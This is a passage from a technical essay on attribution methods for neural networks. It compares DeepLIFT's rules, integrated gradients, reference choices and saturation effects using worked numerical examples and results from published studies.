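For the ReLU in the min network, r is 0, i₁ makes up the positive group and i₂ the negative one.

| | (1, 1.01) | (1.01, 1) |
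|---|---|---|
| P and N | 1 and −1.01 | 1.01 and −1 |
| Δ⁺ | ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5 | ½ × 1.01 + ½ × 0.01 = 0.51 |
| Δ⁻ | ½ × 0 + ½ × (−1) = −0.5 | ½ × 0 + ½ × (−1) = −0.5 |
| Score of i₁ | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 1.01 − 0.51 = 0.5 |
| Score of i₂ | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The scores match the Shapley values and no longer jump. The Rescale rule does not capture the role of i₁ at (1.01, 1) because it uses only the net change of 0.01 in the ReLU's input, where i₂ has cancelled most of i₁.

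*Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) describes the Rescale rule as a Shapley value with one group and RevealCancel as one with two. Using more groups is possible, but the computation grows exponentially with their number. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) shows that RevealCancel still divides each group's share as the Rescale rule would. For the capped sum with inputs of 3 and 1, both contributions to the ReLU are negative, so they fall in the same group. RevealCancel therefore gives the inputs 0.75 and 0.25, as the Rescale rule does, while the Shapley value gives them equal shares.

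RevealCancel can also introduce a jump of its own in a deeper network. When a hidden unit feeds another unit, its whole contribution goes into one group, depending on whether the total is positive or negative. Take

h = ReLU(a − b + 10)

y = ReLU(h + c − d − 10)

with zeros as the reference and b = 1, c = 2 and d = 1. If a is slightly above 1, h is slightly above its reference value of 10 and joins c in the positive group. This group raises y by about 2 if it changes first and by about 1 if it changes second. The average is 1.5 for a total contribution of 2, so the multiplier is 0.75. If a is slightly below 1, h joins d in the negative group. That group lowers y by 0 or 1, depending on the order, so its multiplier is 0.5. As a passes 1, its score jumps from about 0.5 to 0.75 and the score of b from −0.5 to −0.75, while y stays close to 1. The Rescale rule has no jump here, since its multiplier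 for y is 1 on both sides.

### Cancellation or noise

Shrikumar and colleagues prefer the Rescale rule in some cases. Suppose a unit computes ReLU(z − 2) because smaller values of z are only noise, and contributions of 3 and −2.5 bring z from 0 to 0.5. The unit's output stays at 0, and the Rescale rule gives both contributions 0. RevealCancel gives them 0.5 and −0.5, because the positive contribution alone would have turned the unit on. It then passes these scores back to the inputs, even though the unit's output did not change. For this reason, Shrikumar and colleagues used RevealCancel only on the last hidden layer of a network that takes DNA sequences as input.

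At (1, 1.01), the ReLU in the min network is also off because two contributions cancel. The network uses this cancellation to compare its inputs, so setting the ReLU's multiplier to 0 hides the role of i₂. The formula is the same in both cases, so choosing between the rules requires some knowledge of what a layer does, which users of a trained network often lack.

### Positive and negative scores in deep networks

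Separating signs creates a different problem in methods that pass only positive scores backward. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) prove in *When Explanations Lie* that these methods' heat maps depend less and less on the later layers as networks get deeper. At each layer, the methods multiply the list of scores by a matrix with no negative entries. Under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices turns every starting list into nearly the same pattern.

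A small example shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose two units each pass their scores to the same two inputs. The first unit doubles the score it passes to the first input and passes it unchanged to the second, and the second unit does the reverse. Each input adds the scores it receives, and the same rule applies at every layer. Starting scores of (1, 0) and (0, 1) become (2, 1) and (1, 2) after one layer, and (14, 13) and (13, 14) after three. The starting scores determine which class the heat map explains, but after three layers they make little difference to the result. In one test, a variant of layer-wise relevance propagation produced almost identical heat maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on the same image.

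To measure the effect, Sixt and colleagues replaced the scores at a late layer with two sets of random numbers, passed both sets backward, and compared the directions of the results. They tested a small network and two large image classifiers, using 200 images for each. The cosine similarity, which is 1 when the directions are the same, reached at least 0.99 for every modified form of backpropagation except DeepLIFT. The basic rule of layer-wise relevance propagation, which they class with the gradient methods, also did not converge to a single direction.

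DeepLIFT also keeps positive and negative scores apart, but its rule for weighted sums lets them mix. A negative weight turns a negative score into a positive one. The min network needs this because i₂ raises the output by lowering a ReLU that reduces the output. When Sixt and colleagues removed this mixing, DeepLIFT's scores converged too. Negative entries alone do not prevent convergence, since some variants of layer-wise relevance propagation that include them still converged.

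Deep Taylor LRP, whose scores changed most smoothly in the moving-digit test by Montavon, Samek and Müller, was among the methods that failed. A heat map that hardly depends on the later layers cannot jump when those layers change their behaviour, so on deep networks the scores may be smooth partly because the method makes little use of those layers.

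## One input explained from several references

The Rescale rule and integrated gradients both explain the difference between two inputs, so the scores depend on the reference as much as on the actual input. One unit is enough to show this:

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 10)

Suppose that x₁ is the profit from a small business and x₂ the wages from a job, both in thousands of dollars, and that the first 10 are free of tax. Then y is the taxable income, which is 2 at (8, 4). From a reference of (0, 0), the sum inside the ReLU rises by 12 and the output by 2. The Rescale multiplier is 1/6, and the inputs get 8/6 = 1.33 and 4/6 = 0.67. Other references give the same person other scores:

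| Reference | Output there | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| (−5, 0) | 0 | 1.53 | 0.47 |
| (8, 0) | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| (0, 4) | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| (10, 10) | 10 | −2 | −6 |

Integrated gradients gives the same scores in every row. The wages account for all the taxable income when the reference is a year of equal profit and no wages. Both incomes are lower than in a reference year when each source brought in 10, and both scores are negative.

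### Moving the zero

The reference can also change unintentionally. Suppose a bookkeeper adds 5 to every profit figure and changes the bias to −15 to compensate. The person is now at (13, 4), but their taxable income is still 2, and everyone else's is also unchanged.

| | Original figures | Profit figures raised by 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| Gradient-times-input | 8 and 4 | 13 and 4 |
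| Rescale rule, reference (0, 0) | 1.33 and 0.67 | 1.53 and 0.47 |
| Rescale rule, reference raised too | 1.33 and 0.67 | 1.33 and 0.67 |

In the new figures, a profit of 0 stands for a loss of 5, so a reference of zeros gives the scores that (−5, 0) gave before. Shifting the reference with the data leaves the scores unchanged. This holds for any network, because the input differences stay the same and the first layer receives the same sums as before on both the input and the reference, which keeps all later activations the same.

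Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues ran this test on a trained network in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017). They require input invariance, meaning that a change to the data that doesn't affect the model's behaviour shouldn't affect the explanation either. Their network had three layers of 1,024 ReLUs and classified handwritten digits with 98.3 percent accuracy, using pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). They then made a second network for pixel values from −1 to 0 by changing only the first layer's biases.

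The gradient and guided backpropagation each produced identical heat maps for the two networks. Gradient-times-input, integrated gradients with a reference of zeros, and the basic rule of layer-wise relevance propagation did not. The digits are white on black, so gradient-times-input gives no score to the background in the first encoding, where black is 0, or to the strokes in the second, where white is 0. Integrated gradients with a black reference also produced identical heat maps, because Kindermans and colleagues defined black as the lowest pixel value in the data, which shifted from 0 to −1 with all the other values.

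They then added a chequerboard pattern to every image and again corrected the biases. A uniformly black reference doesn't contain the pattern, so it showed up in the heat maps of integrated gradients. For a third test, they calculated the shift that would make gradient-times-input draw a cat on one digit, and limited it to 0.3 in either direction so that the digit stayed visible. The cat also appeared in the heat maps of integrated gradients, with either reference. Of the attribution methods, only PatternAttribution, which derives its reference from the covariance of the data, passed all three tests.

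These failures are evidence against fixed rules for choosing a reference more than against references in general. Adding the chequerboard to the black reference too would have restored the original scores. An average of the training images would have passed the test without any correction, since a pattern added to every image is also in their average. The same reasoning applies to DeepLIFT, which Kindermans and colleagues did not test. They note that normalising the data to undo the shift would protect many methods, but other transformations could still cause failures.

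Preprocessing can cause the same problem. Image software often subtracts the average colour from every pixel before passing the image to the network. An array of zeros then represents a solid image of the average colour, so someone who gives it to an attribution program as "black" is using a reference they didn't intend.

### A unit that is off at both ends

*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* also uses the unit ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2), which is off at (0, 0), to argue against integrated gradients. The paper assumes a reference of (−1, −1). Along the line from the reference to the input, the sum inside the ReLU rises from −4 to −2, so the unit stays off and x₁ and x₂ both score zero. The paper treats this as a failure because raising x₁ to 2.1 would raise the output to 0.1.

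Moving from (−1, −1) to (0, 0) doesn't change the output, so zero is the right attribution for both inputs. Changing the inputs one at a time, in either order, also has no effect, so the Shapley values are zero too. If the unit is on at the reference, the attributions explain why it is off at (0, 0), but how they divide the credit depends on the reference. From (2, 2), each input gets −1, as before. From (3, 0), the first input gets −1 and the second gets 0, and from (0, 3) the reverse. All three explanations are true, since either input alone could have turned the unit on.

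HETA's main remedy would not help with this example. It adds a score for curvature, the rate at which the slopes change, measured at the actual input. But the unit is flat all around (0, 0), so its curvature there is also zero. HETA also masks one input and compares the outputs, but this finds an effect only if the replacement value turns the unit on, so the result again depends on a choice of reference.

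Inputs can get nonzero scores even when the output is the same at both ends. The output is 1 at both (3, 0) and (0, 3), but the Rescale rule and integrated gradients give the inputs scores of −3 and 3. The scores are nonzero because the unit stays on the whole way while one input replaces the other.

### Black pixels

In the tax example, profit got a score of 0 from the reference (8, 0) because it was 8 in both years. Any method that multiplies by the difference from the reference gives zero to an input that equals its reference value, so with a black reference, every black pixel scores zero. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives the example of a black camera, whose dark pixels almost certainly helped the network recognise it. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, demonstrate the effect on a large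 image classifier and note that any constant reference has the same problem; a white one, for example, gives white pixels a score of zero.

The zeros are defensible when the reference is a black image, because that image already contains the camera's dark pixels. The photograph adds the brighter surroundings that outline the camera. But a reader who sees a blank area in a heat map will probably conclude that the network didn't use it.

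Ancona and colleagues call zero a reasonable but arbitrary reference. In a network without biases whose units output 0 when their weighted inputs sum to 0, an input of zeros gives an output of zero for every class, and they report that the output is often near zero even with biases. This supports zero as a neutral input for the network as a whole, but it does not show that a single black pixel carries no information.

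In medical images, attribution can miss signs of disease if the reference has similar values. Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, studied manometry, which records pressure along the oesophagus. In some disorders the normal waves of muscle contraction are absent, so the recorded pressures are low. A reference of zeros is close to those values, so the recording barely differs from it in the region that reveals the disease.

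### Averaging over references

Erion and colleagues' method, expected gradients, averages integrated gradients over many references from the training data instead of relying on one. Computing a full integral for each reference would be slow, so they estimate the average by sampling. For each sample, they draw one training example and one random point on the line from it to the input, then multiply the gradient at that point by the input's difference from the example. The average of these products approaches the exact score as more samples are drawn. On a synthetic dataset of 1,000 examples, 100 to 200 samples were enough for the scores to settle.

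DeepSHAP averages DeepLIFT scores over references in a similar way, and researchers who study DNA often use several shuffled copies of the sequence as references. A pixel or DNA letter that matches one reference usually differs from others, so it can still get a nonzero score.

Completeness holds in an averaged form, in which the averaged scores add up to the output minus the average output over the references. In the tax example, averaging over (0, 0) and (10, 10) gives scores of −0.33 and −2.67, which add up to −3. This equals the output, 2, minus 5, the average of the reference outputs 0 and 10. Averaging hides the fact that both scores were positive from one reference and negative from the other.

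Averaging over references can also change which input value wrongly gets a score of zero, without fixing the problem. In a linear model, an input with value x and slope w gets w × (x − r) from a reference value r. The average over all references is w × (x − r̄), where r̄ is the average reference value, so an input equal to r̄ gets zero however large its slope. In a nonlinear network, the contributions from lower and higher references need not cancel exactly, but a pixel of average brightness can still get a misleadingly small score.

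Erion and colleagues compared expected gradients with integrated gradients in 18 tests on synthetic data with groups of correlated features. Expected gradients did better in 17, mostly by small margins. In one typical test, expected gradients scored 3.73, integrated gradients 3.67, and random attributions 0.03. All the tests hide features by replacing them with their mean, values drawn from the data, or estimates based on the other features. This may favour a method whose references come from the same data.

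*Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023) reports that expected gradients often overstates the importance of irrelevant background in photographs. One likely reason is that a random reference photograph differs from the input almost everywhere, so almost every pixel can receive a score. The points on the line between the two are also blends of both photographs, unlike anything the network saw in training.

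### Choosing a reference

Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee describe the assumptions behind several common references for images in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020). They found no single best reference, according to a review in *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (Morasso, Dolci and colleagues, 2025). More recent results also show no single best reference.

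*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) tests three references on 500 photographs. The test adds the highest-scoring pixels first and records the network's confidence, then removes them first and records it again. The final score is the first result minus the second, so higher is better.

| Method | Zeros | Average colour | Blurred copy of the input |
|---|---|---|---|
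| Integrated gradients | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
| Guided integrated gradients | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 |
| Spectral integrated gradients | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 |

The second method changes the pixels with small gradients first, and the third introduces coarse structure before fine detail. Using a blurred copy of the image as the reference instead of zeros nearly doubles the score of ordinary integrated gradients, but each method does best with a different reference. The best reference therefore depends on the path. It may also depend on the test, because the values the test substitutes for removed pixels are themselves a reference.

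Geiger and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring how much of the attribution fell outside the area marked as diseased. They compared standard references with artificial healthy versions of the same patient's image. One of the models that generated these versions, a diffusion model, added noise to the patient's image and reconstructed it as healthy without using the classifier.

| Reference for integrated gradients | Manometry | Chest X-ray | Brain MRI |
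|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| Blurred copy | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| Random noise | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| Average over 50 training images | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Average over 50 healthy images | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Healthy version of the same image | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.60 |

On brain scans, averaging over the training data did worse than using zeros as the reference. Using only healthy people's images hardly helped, so most of the gain came from a reference that resembled the patient in everything but the disease. The rule that hides black pixels is useful here, because healthy tissue that looks the same in both images gets a score near zero. But a good reference isn't enough on its own, since a plain map of the differences between the two images put 90 to 97 percent of its total outside the marked area.

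Even with the best reference, most of the attribution fell outside the marked area. The scores could be wrong, but the classifier may also use information from outside the area. Geiger and colleagues found a sign of this when they kept only the scores inside the area and removed the highest-scoring pixels first. The classifier's confidence should have dropped quickly, but it didn't on any of the three datasets. They concluded that removal tests are unsuitable here, since altering the images may also make the classifier unreliable. If the classifier does use information from outside the area, however, overlap with the area measures agreement with medical knowledge, not faithfulness to the network.

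Other recent work favours references that are realistic and lack the feature in question. *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025), which explains classifiers of tissue slides, takes references for tumour slides from tumour-free ones. It avoids the dataset average because that tends to resemble the more common class. *FRInGe* (2026) cites a particle physics study in which averaging over background events gave more meaningful scores than a reference of zeros did.

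For text, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses the vector of a mask token as the reference. This token marked hidden words throughout the model's training. Models that only predict the next word have no such token, and the paper argues that vectors of zeros or padding tokens are unfamiliar states for them, not signs of missing information. This is a good argument for the mask token, but not a measured comparison.

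Morasso and colleagues propose a reference on the decision boundary, where the classifier favours no class, so that a score's sign shows whether the input pushed towards the class or away from it. They tested the idea only on synthetic data. Many points lie on the boundary, so they need a further criterion to pick one for each input. The choice can change the scores. In the tax example, (6, 4) and (8, 2) both lie exactly on the threshold, but using the first as the reference gives all the credit to profit, while using the second gives it all to wages.

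*The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation* (2026) recommends judging explanations by the error between the attribution and the quantity it is meant to explain. This can expose a bad approximation, but checking the total alone cannot select a reference, because every row of the first table adds up exactly to its own difference in output.

Sarpong and Commey include the reference among the choices that studies should report. Recomputing the scores from several plausible references shows which conclusions depend on the reference. In the tax example, any reference with no more profit and no more wages than (8, 4) gives both incomes a score of zero or more, so neither lowered the taxable income. Which contributed more depends on the reference.

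## Image classifiers: how common saturation is in trained networks

Shrikumar and colleagues designed the capped sum to saturate, so it can't show how often trained networks saturate. In 2016, Sundararajan and colleagues measured saturation in GoogLeNet, a 22-layer network that sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet collection. They took 30 random photographs, scaled each from black to full brightness, and recorded the probability of the class that GoogLeNet ranked highest for the original. The probability flattened for all 30, in most cases at about a fifth of full brightness. It flattened even for photographs whose probability at full brightness was well below 1.

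The class scores that go into the final softmax flattened too, so the softmax can't be the only cause. Activations in the inner layers also came close to their final values and then changed little. The class scores of a ReLU network without biases would change linearly with brightness, so the curves must bend because of biases or because some layers normalise their activations.

Sundararajan and colleagues suggest, without testing it, that the gradients of important features vanish only after the network has learned those features. This would explain why a well-trained network can have many saturated units even though such units learn slowly. They also found much less saturation in a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a protein. For 25 active molecules, its output was flat only over roughly the last tenth of the path from the reference to the actual input.

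### Blacking out what the gradient highlights

GoogLeNet classified one photograph as a reflex camera with a probability of 0.9938. Most of the pixels with large gradients lay to the left of the camera or above it. When Sundararajan and colleagues blacked out those regions, the probability rose slightly, to 0.9966, so the classification did not depend on them. In dimmed copies of the photograph, the gradients were much larger, and the largest ones fell on the camera itself. At full brightness, the pixels with large gradients may have been the ones that could still change the probability slightly, but they had not produced it.

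They then compared the gradient with integrated gradients on 150 random photographs. For each method, they blacked out the 5,000 highest-scoring pixels, a tenth of each image, in steps of 100. The probability fell further with integrated gradients. But they doubted the test, because a photograph with black dots looks unnatural, and the probability may fall only because the network wasn't trained on such images.

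A second test used 100 photographs in which people had drawn boxes around the objects. In 82 of the photographs, integrated gradients put a larger share of its scores inside the boxes than the gradient did. The average advantage was 8.4 percentage points. This test has its own weakness, because an object's surroundings can help a network recognise it, as a leaf may help it recognise a butterfly.

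Neither test isolates the effect of saturation. Some of the advantage of integrated gradients may come from multiplying by each pixel's difference from black, which the plain gradient does not do.

### Turning one digit into another

A comparison with gradient-times-input removes that doubt, because both methods multiply by the pixel value. Shrikumar and colleagues made this comparison on a small network that classified handwritten MNIST digits with 99.2 percent accuracy. They tried to turn one digit into another, such as an 8 into a 3 or a 6, by erasing pixels. For each pixel, they subtracted its score for the target digit from its score for the original digit. They erased up to 157 pixels, a fifth of the image, starting with those that had the largest positive differences, and measured how far the log-odds moved towards the target.

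Across 1,000 images, integrated gradients did about as well as gradient-times-input. Using ten intervals instead of five to approximate the average gradient along the path made little difference, so a poor approximation is unlikely to explain the similar results. Shrikumar and colleagues inferred that saturation and discontinuity are uncommon on these images.

The inference is plausible, but the test can miss differences between methods. It uses only the order of the pixels, so two methods can give quite different scores and still select the same pixels to erase. Both methods also give zero to every black pixel, so their scores can differ only on the strokes. DeepLIFT with the RevealCancel rule gave the best results, which got worse when Shrikumar and colleagues used the Rescale rule instead on various layers. On this network, cancellation between positive and negative contributions seems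 to have mattered more than saturation.

*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* compares the same two methods on three networks and three collections of photographs. The result is different here, with integrated gradients doing better in all nine combinations. The paper scores the methods by adding and removing pixels, as in its comparison of references, and higher scores are better. On ImageNet, integrated gradients scored 0.159 with ResNet18, against 0.104 for the other method. The scores were 0.240 against 0.188 with VGG16 and 0.192 against 0.138 with InceptionV3. The attributions explain probabilities, so some of the gain may come from the final softmax rather than from hidden units.

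### Large scores from the flat part of the path

If the output levels off early, most of the path that integrated gradients follows is flat, and the gradients there are still included in the average. *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* measures how much they contribute. It splits the path at the point where the class score has completed 90 percent of its rise and computes attributions for each part. The experiment covered 2,500 ImageNet photographs and three networks, with the logit as the output and a grey image as the reference.

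By completeness, the attributions from the later part add up to only 10 percent of the rise. But individually they were larger than those from the earlier part.

| | Inception-v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction of the path before the split | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.49 |
| Size of the later part's scores relative to the earlier part's | 2.5 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Similarity between the full scores and the earlier part's | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
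| Similarity between the full scores and the later part's | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.87 |

Here, size means the square root of the sum of the squared scores, and similarity means cosine similarity. On all three networks, the heat map from integrated gradients was more similar to the scores from the flat part of the path than to those from the part where the network reached its decision. On Inception-v3, the later part's scores were still 1.6 times as large as the earlier part's when the split was moved to 99 percent of the rise.

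Large scores can add up to little only if positive and negative ones cancel. Adding two terms to the capped sum produces this effect:

F = 1 − ReLU(1 − i₁ − i₂) + 5i₁ − 5i₂

On the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the last two terms cancel, so the output rises from 0 to 1 in the first half and stays at 1 in the second. The slopes with respect to the two inputs are 6 and −4 in the first half and 5 and −5 in the second.

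| Method | i₁ | i₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-times-input | 5 | −5 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 5.5 | −4.5 | 1 |
| First half of the path only | 3 | −2 | 1 |

Here the output is flat only in the direction of the path, whereas in the original capped sum every slope was zero. The GoogLeNet curves could reflect either kind of saturation. A flat curve at full brightness means that the gradient-times-input scores add up to about zero, which violates completeness, but the individual scores need not be zero. In this example, gradient-times-input even comes close to integrated gradients for each input. Networks can therefore have flat curves and still give the two methods similar rankings.

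### Noise or real effects that cancel

One remedy is to keep only the part of the path before the split. *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* tested this by removing pixels in two orders, highest-scoring first and lowest-scoring first, and measuring the area between the two resulting curves. A larger area means a better ranking, and 0 means the order made no difference.

| Part of the path | Inception-v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-19 |
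|---|---|---|---|
| Before the split | 0.284 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| After the split | 0.157 | 0.088 | 0.081 |
| Whole path | 0.249 | 0.146 | 0.128 |

Dropping the flat part improved the ranking by 10 to 17 percent. The scores from the flat part also changed more when the experimenters added slight noise to the image, which suggests that many of them arise by chance from the exact pixel values. But the area for these scores was more than half the area for the earlier part, so they also contained information about the network.

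In the two-input example, dropping the flat part of the path discards real effects. The first input raises the output by 6 if it changes first and by 5 if it changes second, so its Shapley value is 5.5, the same as its score from integrated gradients. Using only the first half of the path cuts this score to 3. The slopes in the second half reflect two strong effects that happen to offset each other. Dropping the flat part therefore helps only to the extent that its slopes are noise, and the flatness of the output doesn't show how much of them is.

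The paper recommends plotting the output and the gradient's size along the path and, if the flat part contributes heavily, comparing the full scores with the truncated ones. It also finds that explaining the probability instead of the logit can reduce the problem when the probability approaches 1, because the softmax then shrinks the gradients from the flat part too.

### Weighting the gradients

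Walker, Jha and colleagues (2023), in *Integrated Decision Gradients*, replace the sharp cut with a gradual weighting. They multiply each gradient on the path by the rate at which the output is changing there:

IDGᵢ = (xᵢ − rᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ × dF/dt dt

The weighting gives no weight to gradients from flat stretches and the most weight to those from the steepest stretch. Walker and colleagues justify it with a new axiom that every point on the path where the output isn't changing must contribute nothing. The two-input example is a reason to doubt the axiom, since the axiom rules out the real effects in the second half.

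Their method does not always preserve completeness when the output never falls as an input rises, although they also claim that it does. The terms (xᵢ − rᵢ) × ∂F/∂xᵢ add up to dF/dt, so the scores add up to the integral of (dF/dt)², not to the change in output. For 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, with a reference of 0, the method gives 2 although the output rises by only 1. The scores can still be useful for ranking inputs within one image, but they are no longer shares of the change in output.

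In tests on 5,000 ImageNet photographs and three networks, the method beat ordinary integrated gradients, the truncated path and two other methods in all 12 comparisons. One test starts with a blurred image, restores the highest-scoring pixels first and averages the network's confidence along the way. On ResNet101, the average was 0.498 for integrated gradients, 0.535 for the truncated path and 0.592 for the method.

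Part of this gain comes from a second change, to the spacing of points along the path. The output often rises within a small fraction of the path, so evenly spaced points can miss most of the rise. Walker and colleagues first trace the output along the path and then place more points where it rises. In a separate comparison on ResNet101, weighting with evenly spaced points raised the result from 0.513 to 0.546, and adding the new spacing raised it to 0.586. The new spacing alone reached 0.532.

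### Changing the route

A different path can avoid noisy gradients instead of giving them less weight. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* uses singular value decomposition to break the difference between the image and the reference into simple patterns, each the product of one column and one row of numbers. The largest patterns usually contain broad shapes, and the smallest contain fine texture and noise. The straight-line path adds all the patterns at the same rate, while the spectral path adds the largest first, with some overlap to keep the path smooth. Like other path methods, it satisfies completeness.

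On the ImageNet test where integrated gradients had scored 0.159, 0.240 and 0.192, the spectral version scored 0.342, 0.374 and 0.378. The gain from changing the route was at least two and a half times the gain that averaging along a straight line had given over gradient-times-input. The exact order of the patterns also matters. Three other ways of going from coarse to fine averaged between 0.273 and 0.351 over all nine combinations of network and dataset, compared with 0.405 for singular value decomposition.

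Explaining logits instead of probabilities lowered the spectral method's results in all nine combinations, by 0.129 on average. This fits the finding that a softmax can suppress gradients from the flat part. However, the test records probabilities, so it may favour scores that explain probabilities.

The paper adds three kinds of test to address the weaknesses of removing pixels. One fills in the missing pixels in a way designed to hide the shape of the removed region, since that shape can reveal the object. Spectral integrated gradients scored 0.267, 0.301 and 0.310 on this test, compared with 0.151, 0.207 and 0.213 for ordinary integrated gradients. Another test removes the highest-scoring pixels from a whole dataset of small images and trains a new network on what remains. With half the pixels removed using spectral integrated gradients, accuracy fell to about 30 percent, lower than for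 any other method. Retraining avoids testing a network on images unlike its training data, but the scores explain the original network's output. The test shows which pixels carry information about the class, and the original network may have used only some of them.

The third kind of test compares the heat maps with the positions of objects, and the spectral method did best in most of these comparisons. The paper states that its mathematical argument covers only how well each step on the path approximates the image, not whether the scores are faithful to the network. The advantage may also be limited to images. In a pilot study on text, the method came close to the results of ordinary integrated gradients only when the patterns overlapped so much that the path was nearly straight.

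### Dividing each step's change

Ordinary integrated gradients can give large scores in a flat stretch because it lets inputs have opposite contributions that cancel. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* rules this out. At each step along the path, it divides the actual change in output among the inputs in shares that are never negative and add up to 1. If gᵢ is the slope for input i, its share is

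e^(gᵢ²/τ) / (e^(g₁²/τ) + … + e^(gₙ²/τ))

A step in which the output hardly changes therefore adds almost nothing to any score, however large the slopes. The temperature τ controls how evenly the method divides the change among the inputs. A small τ gives nearly all of it to the inputs with the steepest slopes, and a large τ gives all inputs nearly equal shares. The experiments mostly use τ = 3.

Completeness holds, but the shares don't reflect the signs of the slopes. In the two-input example, the method gives i₁ about 0.999 and i₂ about 0.001, so i₂ gets a small positive score even though it lowers the output by 4 or 5. An input with no effect on the output also gets a positive share whenever the output rises, because e⁰ is 1, not 0. Bach and colleagues' counterexample had the same weakness.

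Results on six ImageNet networks depend heavily on the test. When the test uses only how the pixels are ranked, the new method leads the strongest competitor by an average of 0.44 percent, which is practically a tie. It leads by about 28 percent in matching the outlines of objects and about 55-fold in stability under slight noise. However, two of the three stability measures depend on the absolute size of the pixel scores, so spreading the same total thinly over many pixels improves them. The third measures relative change, and lower is better. On ResNet101, the new method gets 1.07, the next best method 12.5 and ordinary integrated gradients 30.3.

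A method can score better even on relative stability by using less information about the network. As τ grows, the scores approach a map in which every pixel has the same value, and such a map changes little when noise is added to the image. The paper's measure of noise in the heat map kept improving as τ increased, but the results on the tests of pixel order and object outlines got worse beyond an intermediate value. The paper cautions that low noise and high stability do not guarantee a faithful explanation.

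Which methods score well also depends on the test. The comparison on ResNet101 includes important direction gradient integration, which divides each step's change in proportion to the squared slopes, and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image.

| Method | Confidence as the top pixels return | Overlap with the object |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.395 | 0.078 |
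| Important direction gradient integration | 0.492 | 0.021 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.183 | 0.129 |
| Entropy-regularised integrated gradients | 0.489 | 0.162 |

The method that does best in the first column does worst in the second, while SmoothGrad does poorly in the first and well in the second. The overlap is averaged over many cut-offs between the lowest and highest score, so it depends on how the score values are distributed as well as where they are in the image. A map with a few extreme values covers almost none of the object at most cut-offs, even if its scores rank the pixels usefully.

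## Finding motifs in simulated DNA: the jump in practice

Tests on photographs are hard to interpret because nobody knows which pixels a network should have used. Shrikumar and colleagues reduced this problem by generating DNA sequences with known contents and training a network to recognise them.

DNA is a string of four letters, A, C, G and T. Proteins that control genes attach to it at short patterns of letters called motifs. The protein GATA1, for example, attaches to patterns such as GATAA and GATTA. Because the patterns vary, biologists describe a motif by the probability of each letter at each position. The match score of a stretch of DNA compares these probabilities with the letters' background frequencies:

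match score = ln(p₁/q₁) + ln(p₂/q₂) + … + ln(pₙ/qₙ)

Here pᵢ is the probability that the motif has the observed letter at position i, and qᵢ is that letter's background frequency. Suppose a motif has a G at some position 90 percent of the time and an A 5 percent of the time, and that G makes up 20 percent of the background and A 30 percent. A G there adds ln(0.9/0.2) = 1.5 to the score, and an A subtracts 1.8. A total score of 7 means the letters are about 1,100 times as likely under the motif as under the background.

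### The simulated sequences

Each background sequence had 200 random letters, with probabilities of 0.3 each for A and T and 0.2 each for C and G. Shrikumar and colleagues inserted up to three copies each of the motifs for GATA1 and another protein, TAL1. A quarter of the sequences contained both motifs, a quarter only GATA1, a quarter only TAL1, and a quarter neither. The network had two convolutional layers, which apply the same units to every short stretch of the sequence, followed by an averaging layer and a fully connected layer. Its three tasks were to detect whether both motifs were present, whether GATA1 was, and whether TAL1 was.

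The network receives four inputs per position, one for each letter, with 1 for the letter present and 0 for the others. The reference had the background frequencies of A, C, G and T (0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3) at every position, so an A differs from it by 0.7, −0.2, −0.2 and −0.3. For a fair comparison, gradient-times-input also used these differences instead of the raw inputs.

Using differences from the reference also removes an arbitrary part of the gradient. Suppose a model adds 1 to its output for an A at some position and 0 for any other letter. A second model with weights of 6, 5, 5 and 5 and a bias of −5 gives the same output for every real sequence, because exactly one of the four inputs is 1. Multiplying gradients by inputs gives the A a score of 1 in the first model and 6 in the second. Multiplying gradients by the differences, summed over the four inputs, gives 0.7 in both, because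 the differences add up to zero, so the extra 5 in each weight cancels.

In *Toward Interpretable and Generalizable AI in Regulatory Genomics*, Nagai, Murphy and colleagues (2026) say that gradient-based scores for DNA are noisy partly because a gradient also reflects input changes that don't produce a real sequence. They add that training for accuracy doesn't make a network smooth, so its gradients can be unstable even when its predictions are good.

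### A sudden rise at a match score of 7

For each test sequence, Shrikumar and colleagues took the five best matches to each motif and added up the attribution scores inside each match. Stronger matches should get higher totals, and TAL1 matches should score high for the TAL1 task and low for the GATA1 task.

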